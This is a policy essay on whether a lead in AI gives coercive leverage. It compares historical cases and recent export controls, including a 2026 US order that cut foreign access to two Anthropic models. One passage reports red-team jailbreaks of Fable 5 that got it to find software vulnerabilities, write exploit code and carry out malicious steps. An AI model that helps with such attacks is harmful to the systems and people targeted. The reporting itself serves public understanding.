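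Members of the Zollverein could veto tariff changes, but its treaties ran for fixed terms, usually twelve years, so Prussia could threaten not to renew them each time they expired. In 1862 Prussia signed a trade treaty with France that several southern states disliked. It announced that it would let the Zollverein lapse unless they accepted the treaty, and by the end of 1864 they had all done so.

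But economic dependence did not make the members politically obedient. When Prussia went to war with Austria in 1866, Bavaria, Württemberg, Saxony and Hanover all fought on Austria's side, though the members kept collecting the common duties during the war. Prussia won, and in 1867 it replaced the vetoes with a customs council and an elected customs parliament. Prussia had the most influence in both, according to Infoplease, an online encyclopedia. The reform caused fierce debates in Bavaria's legislature, which Elena Kempf describes. The upper chamber wanted to keep Bavaria's veto but gave way when Prussia threatened to end the customs treaty.

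The Zollverein lasted until 1871, when the new German Empire took over its work. Prussia had got its way on trade for 37 years by threatening to exclude its neighbours, but it needed a war to control anything beyond trade.

### How the old trade agreement gave way to the WTO

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 set the rules for most world trade until the 1990s. Its central rule, most-favoured-nation treatment, required any member that lowered a tariff for one country to lower it for every other member, immediately and unconditionally. Developing countries could therefore sell more to rich countries without opening their own markets much in return.

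By the 1980s, the United States and the EC wanted more from other GATT members, including protection for patents and copyrights and rules on trade in services. Richard Steinberg, a legal scholar and former lawyer for the US Trade Representative, describes how they got it. According to his *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (2009), the United States produced about 65% of GATT members' combined output in the early years, but less than 40% by 1973, when the EC produced more than 20%. After that, neither could easily impose terms alone, but together they controlled access to the world's two largest markets.

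The United States and the European Community could not shut out GATT members that refused their terms, because the most-favoured-nation rule prevented it. In 1991 they decided to leave, under a plan their negotiators called "the power play". Both would withdraw from the 1947 agreement and sign a new one, GATT 1994, which had substantially the same content but was legally separate. Only countries that accepted every agreement of the new World Trade Organization (WTO) would get most-favoured-nation treatment under GATT 1994. To keep its access to the American and European markets, a country would have to accept even the agreements that most developing countries had refused before.

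The legal record fits this account. Moore (1996), in *The Decisions Bridging the GATT 1947 and the WTO Agreement*, notes that the negotiators ended the round with a new treaty instead of amending the old one. In November 1994 the American deputy ambassador to GATT told the *Wall Street Journal* that the United States would give notice of withdrawal once Congress had voted on the new agreement. According to SUNS (1994), a news service that covers trade talks from the developing countries' side, he expected unresolved disputes under the old rules to "go up in smoke". GATT's members eased the change by letting the two systems run side by side for a year, and the old agreement ended at the close of 1995. Nearly all of its 128 parties had joined the WTO by early 1997.

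That doesn't prove the threat made them join. India, Mexico and many other developing countries were already opening their economies for their own reasons, and rich countries had promised to phase out their quotas on textile imports over ten years. But Michael Finger and Philip Schuler of the World Bank estimated in 1999 that carrying out just three parts of the package could cost a poor country about $150 million, more than a year's development budget for many of the poorest.

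GATT and the WTO formally decide by consensus. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) concludes that members have usually started rounds of negotiation by bargaining within the rules, but that powerful members have then closed the rounds by using pressure from outside the rules. The results may leave some countries worse off than before. Steinberg calls this "organized hypocrisy" because every government formally consents.

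Steinberg gives two main reasons why the United States and the EC could not repeat the manoeuvre. First, developing countries learned to combine their demands on many issues, so a concession on a single issue was no longer enough to get one of them to agree. Second, by 2009 the EC had signed separate trade agreements covering about 40 countries, and the United States had signed them with 15. These agreements contained their own most-favoured-nation promises, so the partners would keep their market access even if the two powers left the WTO. The next round of negotiations, which began in Doha in 2001, never produced the broad agreement the two powers had wanted.

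Steinberg expected the WTO's appeal court to keep opening markets when negotiators couldn't. It did so for some years, and the United States came to object to its rulings. Washington blocked the appointment of new judges, and from December 2019 the court could no longer hear appeals. No member has left the WTO, so in that sense the system has lasted for more than 30 years. But the United States, which did the most to create the system, lost the power to steer it and then disabled the court, the part of the system that constrained Washington most.

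### Britain's telegraph cables

In 1892 British companies owned two-thirds of the world's submarine telegraph cables, according to the historians Daniel Headrick and Pascal Griset. They also owned 24 of the 30 ships that could lay cables, and most of the gum that insulated the wires passed through British-ruled Singapore. A foreign company that wanted to build a long line usually had to buy British equipment and often needed permission to land its cable on British territory.

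Britain demanded little in return during peacetime. The cables belonged to private companies that wanted as many customers as possible, and foreign governments sent their telegrams through London because the service was good. Britain cared more about protecting its own messages. It spent heavily on the "All-Red Line", a chain of cables around the world that landed only on British or colonial territory, and completed it in 1902. In 1911, a government committee calculated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain.

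Britain's control of telegraph cables became visible in 1899, when it censored telegrams to and from southern Africa during its war with the Boers. France and Germany, already worried about depending on British lines, put more money into their own. Germany opened a cable to New York by way of the Azores in 1900 and a second in 1904. These cables would protect German messages from British censors in peacetime, but the British navy could still cut them in a war.

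On 5 August 1914, within hours of entering the First World War, Britain sent a ship to cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Germany could still send messages by radio, which the British could intercept, or ask neutral diplomats to carry them. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used an American diplomatic line to send a proposal for an alliance with Mexico against the United States. The line ran through London, where British codebreakers read the telegram. Britain gave it to the Americans, who entered the war in April. They had other reasons, above all German submarine attacks on their ships, but the telegram helped turn public opinion, so Britain gained more from reading it than it would have from blocking it.

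The blogger aashishreddy, who compares the cables with advanced AI, points out that Britain could use them to coerce others through decisions about routing, prices and censorship. Because this needed no treaty, the coercion was flexible and easy to deny, but nobody was obliged to stay. By 1923 the British share of the world's cables had fallen to about 43%, even though the victors had taken over Germany's lines.

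Radio then made cables less important. The Marconi company had tried to lock in its early lead by forbidding its ship and shore operators to exchange ordinary messages with stations that used other equipment. Other governments, led by Germany, responded with a 1906 international convention requiring coastal stations to accept messages from ships whatever equipment they carried. In 1926 and 1927 new short-wave stations linked Britain with Canada, Australia, South Africa and India for much less than a cable cost, and soon took about half of the cables' traffic on these routes. The British government merged its cable and radio businesses so that the cables would survive. Britain had dominated the cable network for about half a century, but had denied a major rival the use of it only during the four years of the war.

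### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. In June 1946 the American representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations to put atomic energy under common control. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

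This order of events was the main difficulty. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had atomic weapons and knew how to make more. The authority Baruch proposed would also answer to a United Nations in which the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out the controls. Neither side could be sure that the other would carry out its later steps. The UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan needed Soviet consent and never got it.

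Baruch offered a system without attaching a threat, but the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to go further. In his 1946 article *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War*, he argued that wars would continue until an international government had a monopoly of serious weapons, and that once several countries had atomic bombs, the next great war would be a catastrophe. He thought the Soviet Union probably wouldn't join willingly, so the United States and its allies should put pressure on it while they were still ahead, "even to the extent of risking war". He was fairly confident that it would give in.

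Russell's argument is vulnerable because it assumes that winning an early war would produce a lasting world government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war in the late 1940s would do 100 units of harm, a later war between two nuclear powers would do 1,000, and the Soviet Union had a 50% chance of yielding to a threat. The expected harm from making the threat is then 50 units, and waiting is worse if the chance of the later war is above 5%. Even modest fears of a later war therefore seem to support Russell's conclusion. But if victory left an exhausted West trying to occupy Russia, the world might suffer the early war and face the later danger as well.

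In a 1948 letter, Russell said he expected a war to devastate Western Europe but still thought it would be worth fighting. In the 1950s he denied having held such views, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview. Scholars still disagree about whether he wanted a war or only a threat that he expected to succeed. The difference matters less than it seems, because a government that threatens war has to decide whether to fight if the threat fails.

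The American government never made the threat, and historians have offered several explanations. George Quester wrote a book on the question, *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000). One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. According to declassified figures that David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982, it had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Crews would have had to assemble each bomb before using it, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. President Truman did not get a full briefing on the size of the stockpile until April 1947.

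This explains American caution less well by 1949, when the United States had more than 100 bombs. But that year a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a successful atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% and would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could probably have overrun Western Europe, and American bombs could have done little to prevent it. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years because soldiers wanted to go home and their families wanted them back. Truman also thought the bomb was unlike other weapons. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he told his advisers that it killed women and children and was not for military use.

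American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to catch up. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), traces this belief partly to a secret attempt by the United States and Britain to buy up the world's best uranium ore. Groves thought they had nearly all of it, but the Soviet Union found enough uranium in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe it occupied. It also had spies in the American project, and its first bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought a Soviet bomb was most likely in mid-1953.

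David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives reasons to doubt that an American threat would have worked. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb two weeks after Hiroshima. He did not expect an early American attack, and he thought any sign of weakness would invite more pressure, so Soviet diplomats became harder to deal with. But he was careful to avoid open war, and he lifted the Berlin blockade without getting what he wanted. He might have yielded to an explicit ultimatum that he believed, but nobody issued one. We can therefore learn more from the American nuclear monopoly about why a leader might hold back than about how a rival would respond.

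### Why two succeeded and two did not

The table compares the cases on four points that could explain the difference.

| | Cost to the leader of shutting others out | Time others needed for a substitute | Limits at home | Leader's knowledge of its own lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia | Low, and transit duties brought in money | Decades for inland states | Few; no national parliament | Good |
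| United States and EC | Some lost trade, but far less than a small country would lose | No comparable market existed | Congress had to approve | Good |
| British cables | Low in war, high in peace | 10 to 30 years | Private owners wanted customers | Good, until radio |
| American bomb | Possibly a major war | Four years | Demobilisation and moral doubts | Poor |

Exclusion was easiest for Prussia, which could tax its neighbours' trade for as long as they refused to join, without killing anyone. The Americans and Europeans would have lost some exports by closing their markets, but a small country that stayed out would have lost far more. The United States could not put pressure on the Soviet Union by withholding the bomb, because Soviet factories and farms worked just as well without it. It could only have used the bomb against a refusal by destroying them.

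Imitation may matter even more for AI. The two leaders that succeeded controlled rivers and markets, which their followers could not copy. The two that failed had a lead in technology, which lasted only until others built or stole something similar. An AI leader would also start with a lead in technology. Its advantage could become harder to copy if it used that technology to build a much larger economy, or if other countries came to depend on its systems before they had alternatives. Britain's experience suggests that the followers would start looking for alternatives the first time the leader openly used its control.

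The evidence on domestic limits is more mixed. Congress could have stopped the American withdrawal from GATT, yet the threat still worked, perhaps because it was fairly clear that Congress would approve. Domestic limits restrained the United States more in the 1940s, when a threat might have required soldiers and voters to accept another war. AI could weaken such limits if machines took over the fighting.

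During the nuclear monopoly, American officials overestimated how long their lead would last, which seems to have made waiting look safe. Better information could have made them more willing to bargain early, but it could also have made Russell's argument more popular. Prussian ministers could judge their advantage more easily because they could see it on a map and measure it in customs receipts.

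Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover at most four of those combinations. Prussia had nearly every advantage and the United States of the 1940s had almost none, so any one of the conditions could explain the difference. Even if the cases were a random sample, two successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 93%.

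These cases are not a random sample, because historians write most about episodes that ended dramatically. Choosing others would give a different impression. For example, from 1806 Napoleon tried to close all of Europe to British trade. He controlled or dominated most of the continent, but the ban hurt his allies as well as Britain, smugglers got round it, and he himself sold licences to break it. Russia stopped enforcing it, and his attempt to punish Russia in 1812 destroyed his army. It is also debatable which cases count as successes or failures, because the answer can depend on the date. The Zollverein looks like a failure in 1866, when half its members were fighting its leader, and the British cables look like a success in 1917.

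The order of events within each case is better evidence than the number of cases. Hesse-Cassel refused to join Prussia's customs union for years while its transit revenue held up, then signed within months of losing that revenue. We would expect this if the decision depended on how well a state could do outside the union. It is hard to explain if Hesse-Cassel joined because it had come to see the benefits of a larger market. But its citizens had also been rioting for a change of policy, so even here the loss of revenue may not be the whole explanation.

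## What can those who control AI already cut off?

Prussia could tax its neighbours' trade, and the United States and the European Community could close their markets. The American government first did something comparable with AI in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. The ban lasted less than three weeks. Government restrictions on the chips and minerals that AI depends on have been in place much longer and have had larger effects.

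### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted.

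Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick cited laws on technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use, but did not say what the danger was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had phoned the treasury secretary about the findings. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, denied in a July hearing that a phone call was the basis for the decision. He said the government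 had assessed the risk itself.

Anthropic obeyed but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that probably no company can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute had said his team jailbroke Fable 5 within a few hours and, after two more days, could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps. The article also reports a claim by the presidential adviser David Sacks that the White House had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and that the company's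 chief executive had declined.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Fable 5's users receive answers, not the model itself, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to treat this as a release of the technology. The department had itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had and whether unrestricted models could do the same things, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). But Anthropic had shut the models down within hours, before any court could rule. A government can cut off a model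 on weak legal grounds if the company would rather comply than risk prosecution.

### What users lost, and how access returned

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Companies whose software automatically used the newest Claude model faced interruptions even if all their staff were American, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. They could switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8, though some first had to check whether their contracts and regulators allowed it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said British researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it.

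European politicians treated the episode as a warning. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, said that a country that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight", and many others reacted similarly (Rennolds 2026, *'Wake-up call'*). The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

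On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners and its own foreign staff. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models, a share of its computing power and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

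All of these concessions came from an American company. Washington had asked nothing of France or Britain, so we cannot tell from this case whether either would have given anything up to get the models back. Anthropic built and ran the models, but the government could make it turn them off, and Kessler's agency did so without consulting the departments that normally review export licences. When Kessler was asked in July whether the next company would cooperate voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his agency had tools to limit the spread of their models. By then another developer had released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

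According to Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, Lutnick also warned that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Bove (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the risk of another shutdown threatened the company's plan to sell shares to the public.

### From minerals to models

Access to a model is the last layer of a supply chain. Different countries control different layers, and between them they have restricted access to every layer. The mineral shares in the table are Akimitsu's figures for 2026.

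| Layer | Who controls it | What they have restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | China, with 90% of rare-earth processing and 99% of gallium | Gallium since 2023 and rare earths since April 2025 |
| Chipmaking machines | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States | The most advanced machines for China since 2019, and many others since 2022 |
| AI chips | The United States, with Taiwan | Exports to China since 2022, and to about 45 countries today |
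| Cloud computing | Mostly American companies | Large-scale use by Chinese companies since November 2026 |
| AI models | American companies for the best closed models, Chinese companies for the best open-weight ones | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

China has got the clearest political results, by restricting mineral exports. In April 2025 it answered American tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford had to close a plant in Chicago for a week. That summer the United States dropped new restrictions on chip-design software as part of a deal to restore supplies. In October China announced much wider rules, under which even some foreign-made products would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% of their value. Within a month it agreed to suspend those rules for a year, and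 the United States suspended a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. According to S&P Global, by July 2026 the United States had not added anyone to the blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. That would fit a truce, though there could be other reasons. So a country that trails in AI has already used its strong position in minerals to make the leader hold back some of its own technology restrictions.

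The United States needs other countries' help to control sales of chipmaking machines. In 2019, Washington persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China one of its most advanced machines, and the Netherlands and Japan later restricted sales of older equipment. Washington had some leverage of its own because ASML's machines contain American parts.

The United States controls AI chips more directly, even though Taiwan makes most of them. American law covers chips made abroad if manufacturers use American software or machinery to make them, which includes nearly all advanced chips. The Commerce Department began restricting sales to China in October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries' data centres, so in November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against this.

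### The November rule

The new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Data centres that share work count as one. Running at 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would take about two years to do the computing that Epoch AI estimates went into training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to run a model for its customers or do small experiments, but it can't train a leading model this way without someone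 getting a licence.

The rule also applies to chips that are already in place. If the owner of a data centre in Malaysia starts serving a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips, it will need American permission. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November, when the rule took effect. The June order was doubtful because it was unclear whether using a computer remotely counts as an export. This rule avoids that question by covering the chips and what their owners do with them.

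BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries that already needed licences for advanced chips. It thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips through these five. When it decides on a licence, it will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS. It has also said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The United States is now demanding that other governments help keep chips from China if they want chips themselves, which it did not do in June.

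Malaysia's trade minister had said about a week earlier that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. He may have been responding to American pressure, but he spoke before the rule came out, and Malaysia has its own reasons to track what data centres consume.

Companies with headquarters in the United States can send chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence, as long as monthly reports are filed. A Singaporean company needs a licence to do the same. This gives American cloud companies an advantage in Singapore and gives businesses there a reason to rent from them. The chip rule may make these countries more dependent on American companies for cloud computing too.

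Foreign providers supply about 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure, according to the political party Volt Europa's *Statement on export controls for Anthropic Fable 5*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) says that putting the servers in Europe would not prevent a cutoff, because an American company could still switch off its service from the United States. The council gives two earlier examples. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has had no access to American digital services since the United States put him under sanctions in 2025. Neither case involved advanced AI, but both show that American companies will cut off a whole country or a single person when their government requires it.

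### What members of an American bloc get and give

The United States also tries to attract countries to its AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports programme. Groups of companies put together complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and investment. The order's stated purpose is to spread American technology, standards and governance models, and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

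A buyer gets a working system and perhaps cheaper finance. In return, it accepts that American export controls apply to the package, so Washington may later limit who can use it and for what. The order does not require buyers to give up Chinese systems, but a country that bought every layer from American companies would find it expensive to switch suppliers.

Pax Silica is closer to an alliance. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration calls AI "super intelligence" because Trump has ordered the American government to use that name, as Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains*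 (2026) explains.

Much of the text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), concerns shared aims. Members hope for more varied and trustworthy suppliers, access to one another's technology and a coordinated response when someone uses trade to pressure them. They agree to protect sensitive technologies together and to cooperate in enforcing their rules against "undue access, influence, or control", which in practice probably means restricting Chinese buyers and investors. Five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and the security of AI, are supposed to turn these aims into action. There is little money so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed fund of $250 million, when a single large AI data centre costs billions, and raises the question of how the United States will finance it.

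Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, said that real technological sovereignty comes from deep alliances rather than isolation, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. Singapore's experience raises doubts about how much sovereignty the alliance provides. The day after Singapore signed the declaration, BIS filed the rule that made Singapore's companies apply for licences to import advanced chips. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which also signed, already needed them. Membership may help these countries get licences, but they still have to apply.

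The Netherlands and Taiwan, which have the strongest positions in chipmaking machines and chip manufacturing respectively, did not sign Pax Silica. Its working groups have hardly begun, and members would lose little by leaving. Leaving could become harder if membership became a condition for buying chips.

### How long a cut-off works

The effect of a cut-off depends on how quickly the target can find a replacement, which for models probably takes months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. This suggests that someone who loses a brand-new model can, on average, download an equally good one four months later. Nobody can switch off the downloaded copy. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reports that a Chinese model matched a top American one on important cybersecurity tests just as the June ban ended, so the lag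 may be short even in the field that worried Lutnick.

A cut-off country may not be able to rely on open models being only four months behind. That figure is an average across many kinds of task, and the country might need the one at which open models are furthest behind. A large open-weight model also needs many advanced chips to serve a whole country, so it offers little protection against a government that controls chips. The companies that publish these models could stop, or their governments could stop them. Some of these companies also keep up partly through distillation, which means training on the answers of closed models. The French council believes Chinese laboratories almost certainly narrowed the gap this way. If so, a long ban on access to closed models would also slow the open models that are supposed to replace them.

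Machines take much longer to replace. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells, but that it had not made working chips. The government was aiming to produce them by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Those dates are 9 and 11 years after China lost access to the machines. The restriction has gained the United States and its partners a lot of time, but it also gave China a reason to start building its own.

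China has gone further with chips, discouraging its companies from buying some that Washington was willing to sell. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, then allowed them again within months. By then Chinese regulators were telling companies to avoid the H20 and use domestic chips. Clayton and colleagues describe this kind of defence against future threats.

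Restrictions also hurt suppliers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter when the government first blocked the H20. Anthropic had filed to go public shortly before the June order, and customers who had built products on Fable 5 did not know when it would return. Companies that lose money lobby against the restrictions. Several news outlets thought industry criticism helped end the June ban, though The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that officials have not given this as the reason.

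Europe has so far responded to the June shutdown more with plans than with substitutes. European alternatives to American cloud services can cost up to 40% more, according to an executive at the consulting firm Capgemini quoted in eWeek's *Europe's AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions*. Businesses may not want to pay that much more every year to protect themselves against another 19-day shutdown. European governments may judge the risk differently because they have to consider a much longer cut-off during a serious dispute.

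### Leverage now and after AGI

The strongest leverage now comes from physical goods that take years to replace, and both the United States and China have some. The United States can slow almost any country's AI industry by withholding chips, but China can stop American factories by withholding minerals, and each has backed down at least once. Control over AI models has given less leverage so far.

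The power to cut off access to AI is weak now but may not stay that way. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when Anthropic switched it off, so hardly anyone had come to depend on it, and users could go back to a slightly worse model. No government has yet faced the loss of an AI system that had done much of its country's work for ten years. A four-month lag matters little at AI's present rate of improvement, but it could be decisive during an intelligence explosion.

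The June order was also unusually disruptive for the country that issued it, because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans and had to shut out both. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider checking the nationality of people who use AI. If such checks become routine, a government could cut off one foreign country without affecting its own citizens, so it might be much more willing to try.

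## Would rivals submit, unite or strike first?

A country that falls behind in AI can join the leader's system or accept being outside it. If it is strong enough, it can also unite with other followers against the leader, or attack before the leader gets too far ahead. Its choice depends largely on what it expects the leader to do later.

### The commitment problem

War is costly, so two states could both do better by agreeing in advance to the division they expect a war to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't use its added strength later.

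Suppose a leader and a rival are dividing something worth 1. In a war today, the rival could expect to win 0.5 but lose 0.1 in the fighting, leaving it with 0.4. If it waits, AI will make the leader so strong that the rival will hold only 0.1. The rival therefore fights, unless the leader can bind itself to leave it at least 0.4. The leader would gladly promise that, because it would keep 0.6, compared with 0.4 from a war in which it also lost 0.1. But the rival knows that once the leader is strong enough to take 0.9, it will have no reason to keep its word.

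Fighting can be the rival's better choice even if it isn't certain to decline. If it would still hold 0.5 if the leader's AI fell short of expectations, fighting is better once the chance of decline is above 25%. The damage from war matters just as much. If war did more than 0.4 of damage to the rival, waiting would be better even if the rival were sure to decline.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the danger of war comes from large, rapid shifts in power. A leader can pay a rival now, but it can't make believable promises about the future. Suppose the two are dividing something that yields 1 unit a year for ten years, and fighting today would get the rival 4 of the 10 units. If the rival's strength collapses after one year, the leader can give it at most the whole first year's yield, and the rival then gets 0.1 units in each of the other nine years. That total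 of 1.9 is less than 4, so the rival fights. If its strength instead falls in equal steps over five years, the leader can keep the peace with yearly payments, the first of which would be almost the whole year's yield. The rival would remain strong enough each year that the leader still had reason to make the next payment. An intelligence explosion might leave no time for such payments.

### How an AI lead could become military dominance

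*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of experts who expect the first country with superintelligent AI to dominate the rest. On this view, the leader comes out of an intelligence explosion far ahead and uses its AI to design weapons and run the factories that make them. Eventually it can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself and shut down every other AI programme.

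Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to coercing rivals. A nuclear power deters attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy listed three ways to undermine it. An attacker could destroy all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once, stop its leaders from ordering a launch, or intercept the missiles it fires back.

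### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon doubts that an AI leader could force a nuclear-armed rival to submit. He points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion even though its economy is tiny beside South Korea's or America's. To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, silos and bombers at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could also add decoys, isolate its launch systems more thoroughly from outside networks and prepare ways to deliver a bomb without a missile.

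An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Winter-Levy notes that a single surviving submarine could carry up to 200 warheads.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) replies that nuclear arsenals have been safe because attacking them was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a rival can add missiles more cheaply than the leader can stop them. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, and that at first only the leader would benefit. In his example, interceptors fall to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, so building more missiles no longer helps the rival. The leader could also afford dense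 satellite networks to look for submarines and mobile launchers.

This is the best recent argument that deterrence could fail, because it doesn't require AI to break any law of physics. But Pimpale's figures leave room for doubt about how much AI would cut costs. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, production accounts for 31 to 51% of spending, and research and administration account for the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects production to get cheaper too, since engineers do part of that work and component prices include the suppliers' research costs. Even so, his example assumes a hundredfold cut, and a tenfold cut would only make an interceptor as cheap as a missile.

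The leader would also need many interceptors for each missile, because interceptors in orbit keep moving and most would be in the wrong place when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, puts the number needed to reliably destroy one North Korean missile at more than 1,600. At $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million. Both essays therefore treat missile defence mainly as a way to stop the few missiles that survive a first strike.

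Much depends on whether AI gives the leader new military advantages faster than its rivals can adapt. Winter-Levy warns of "windows of vulnerability" if it does. For part of the Cold War, the US Navy could track Soviet submarines well, but never well enough for a disarming strike. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites but might not notice that the leader's AI had become much better at interpreting data the leader already collected.

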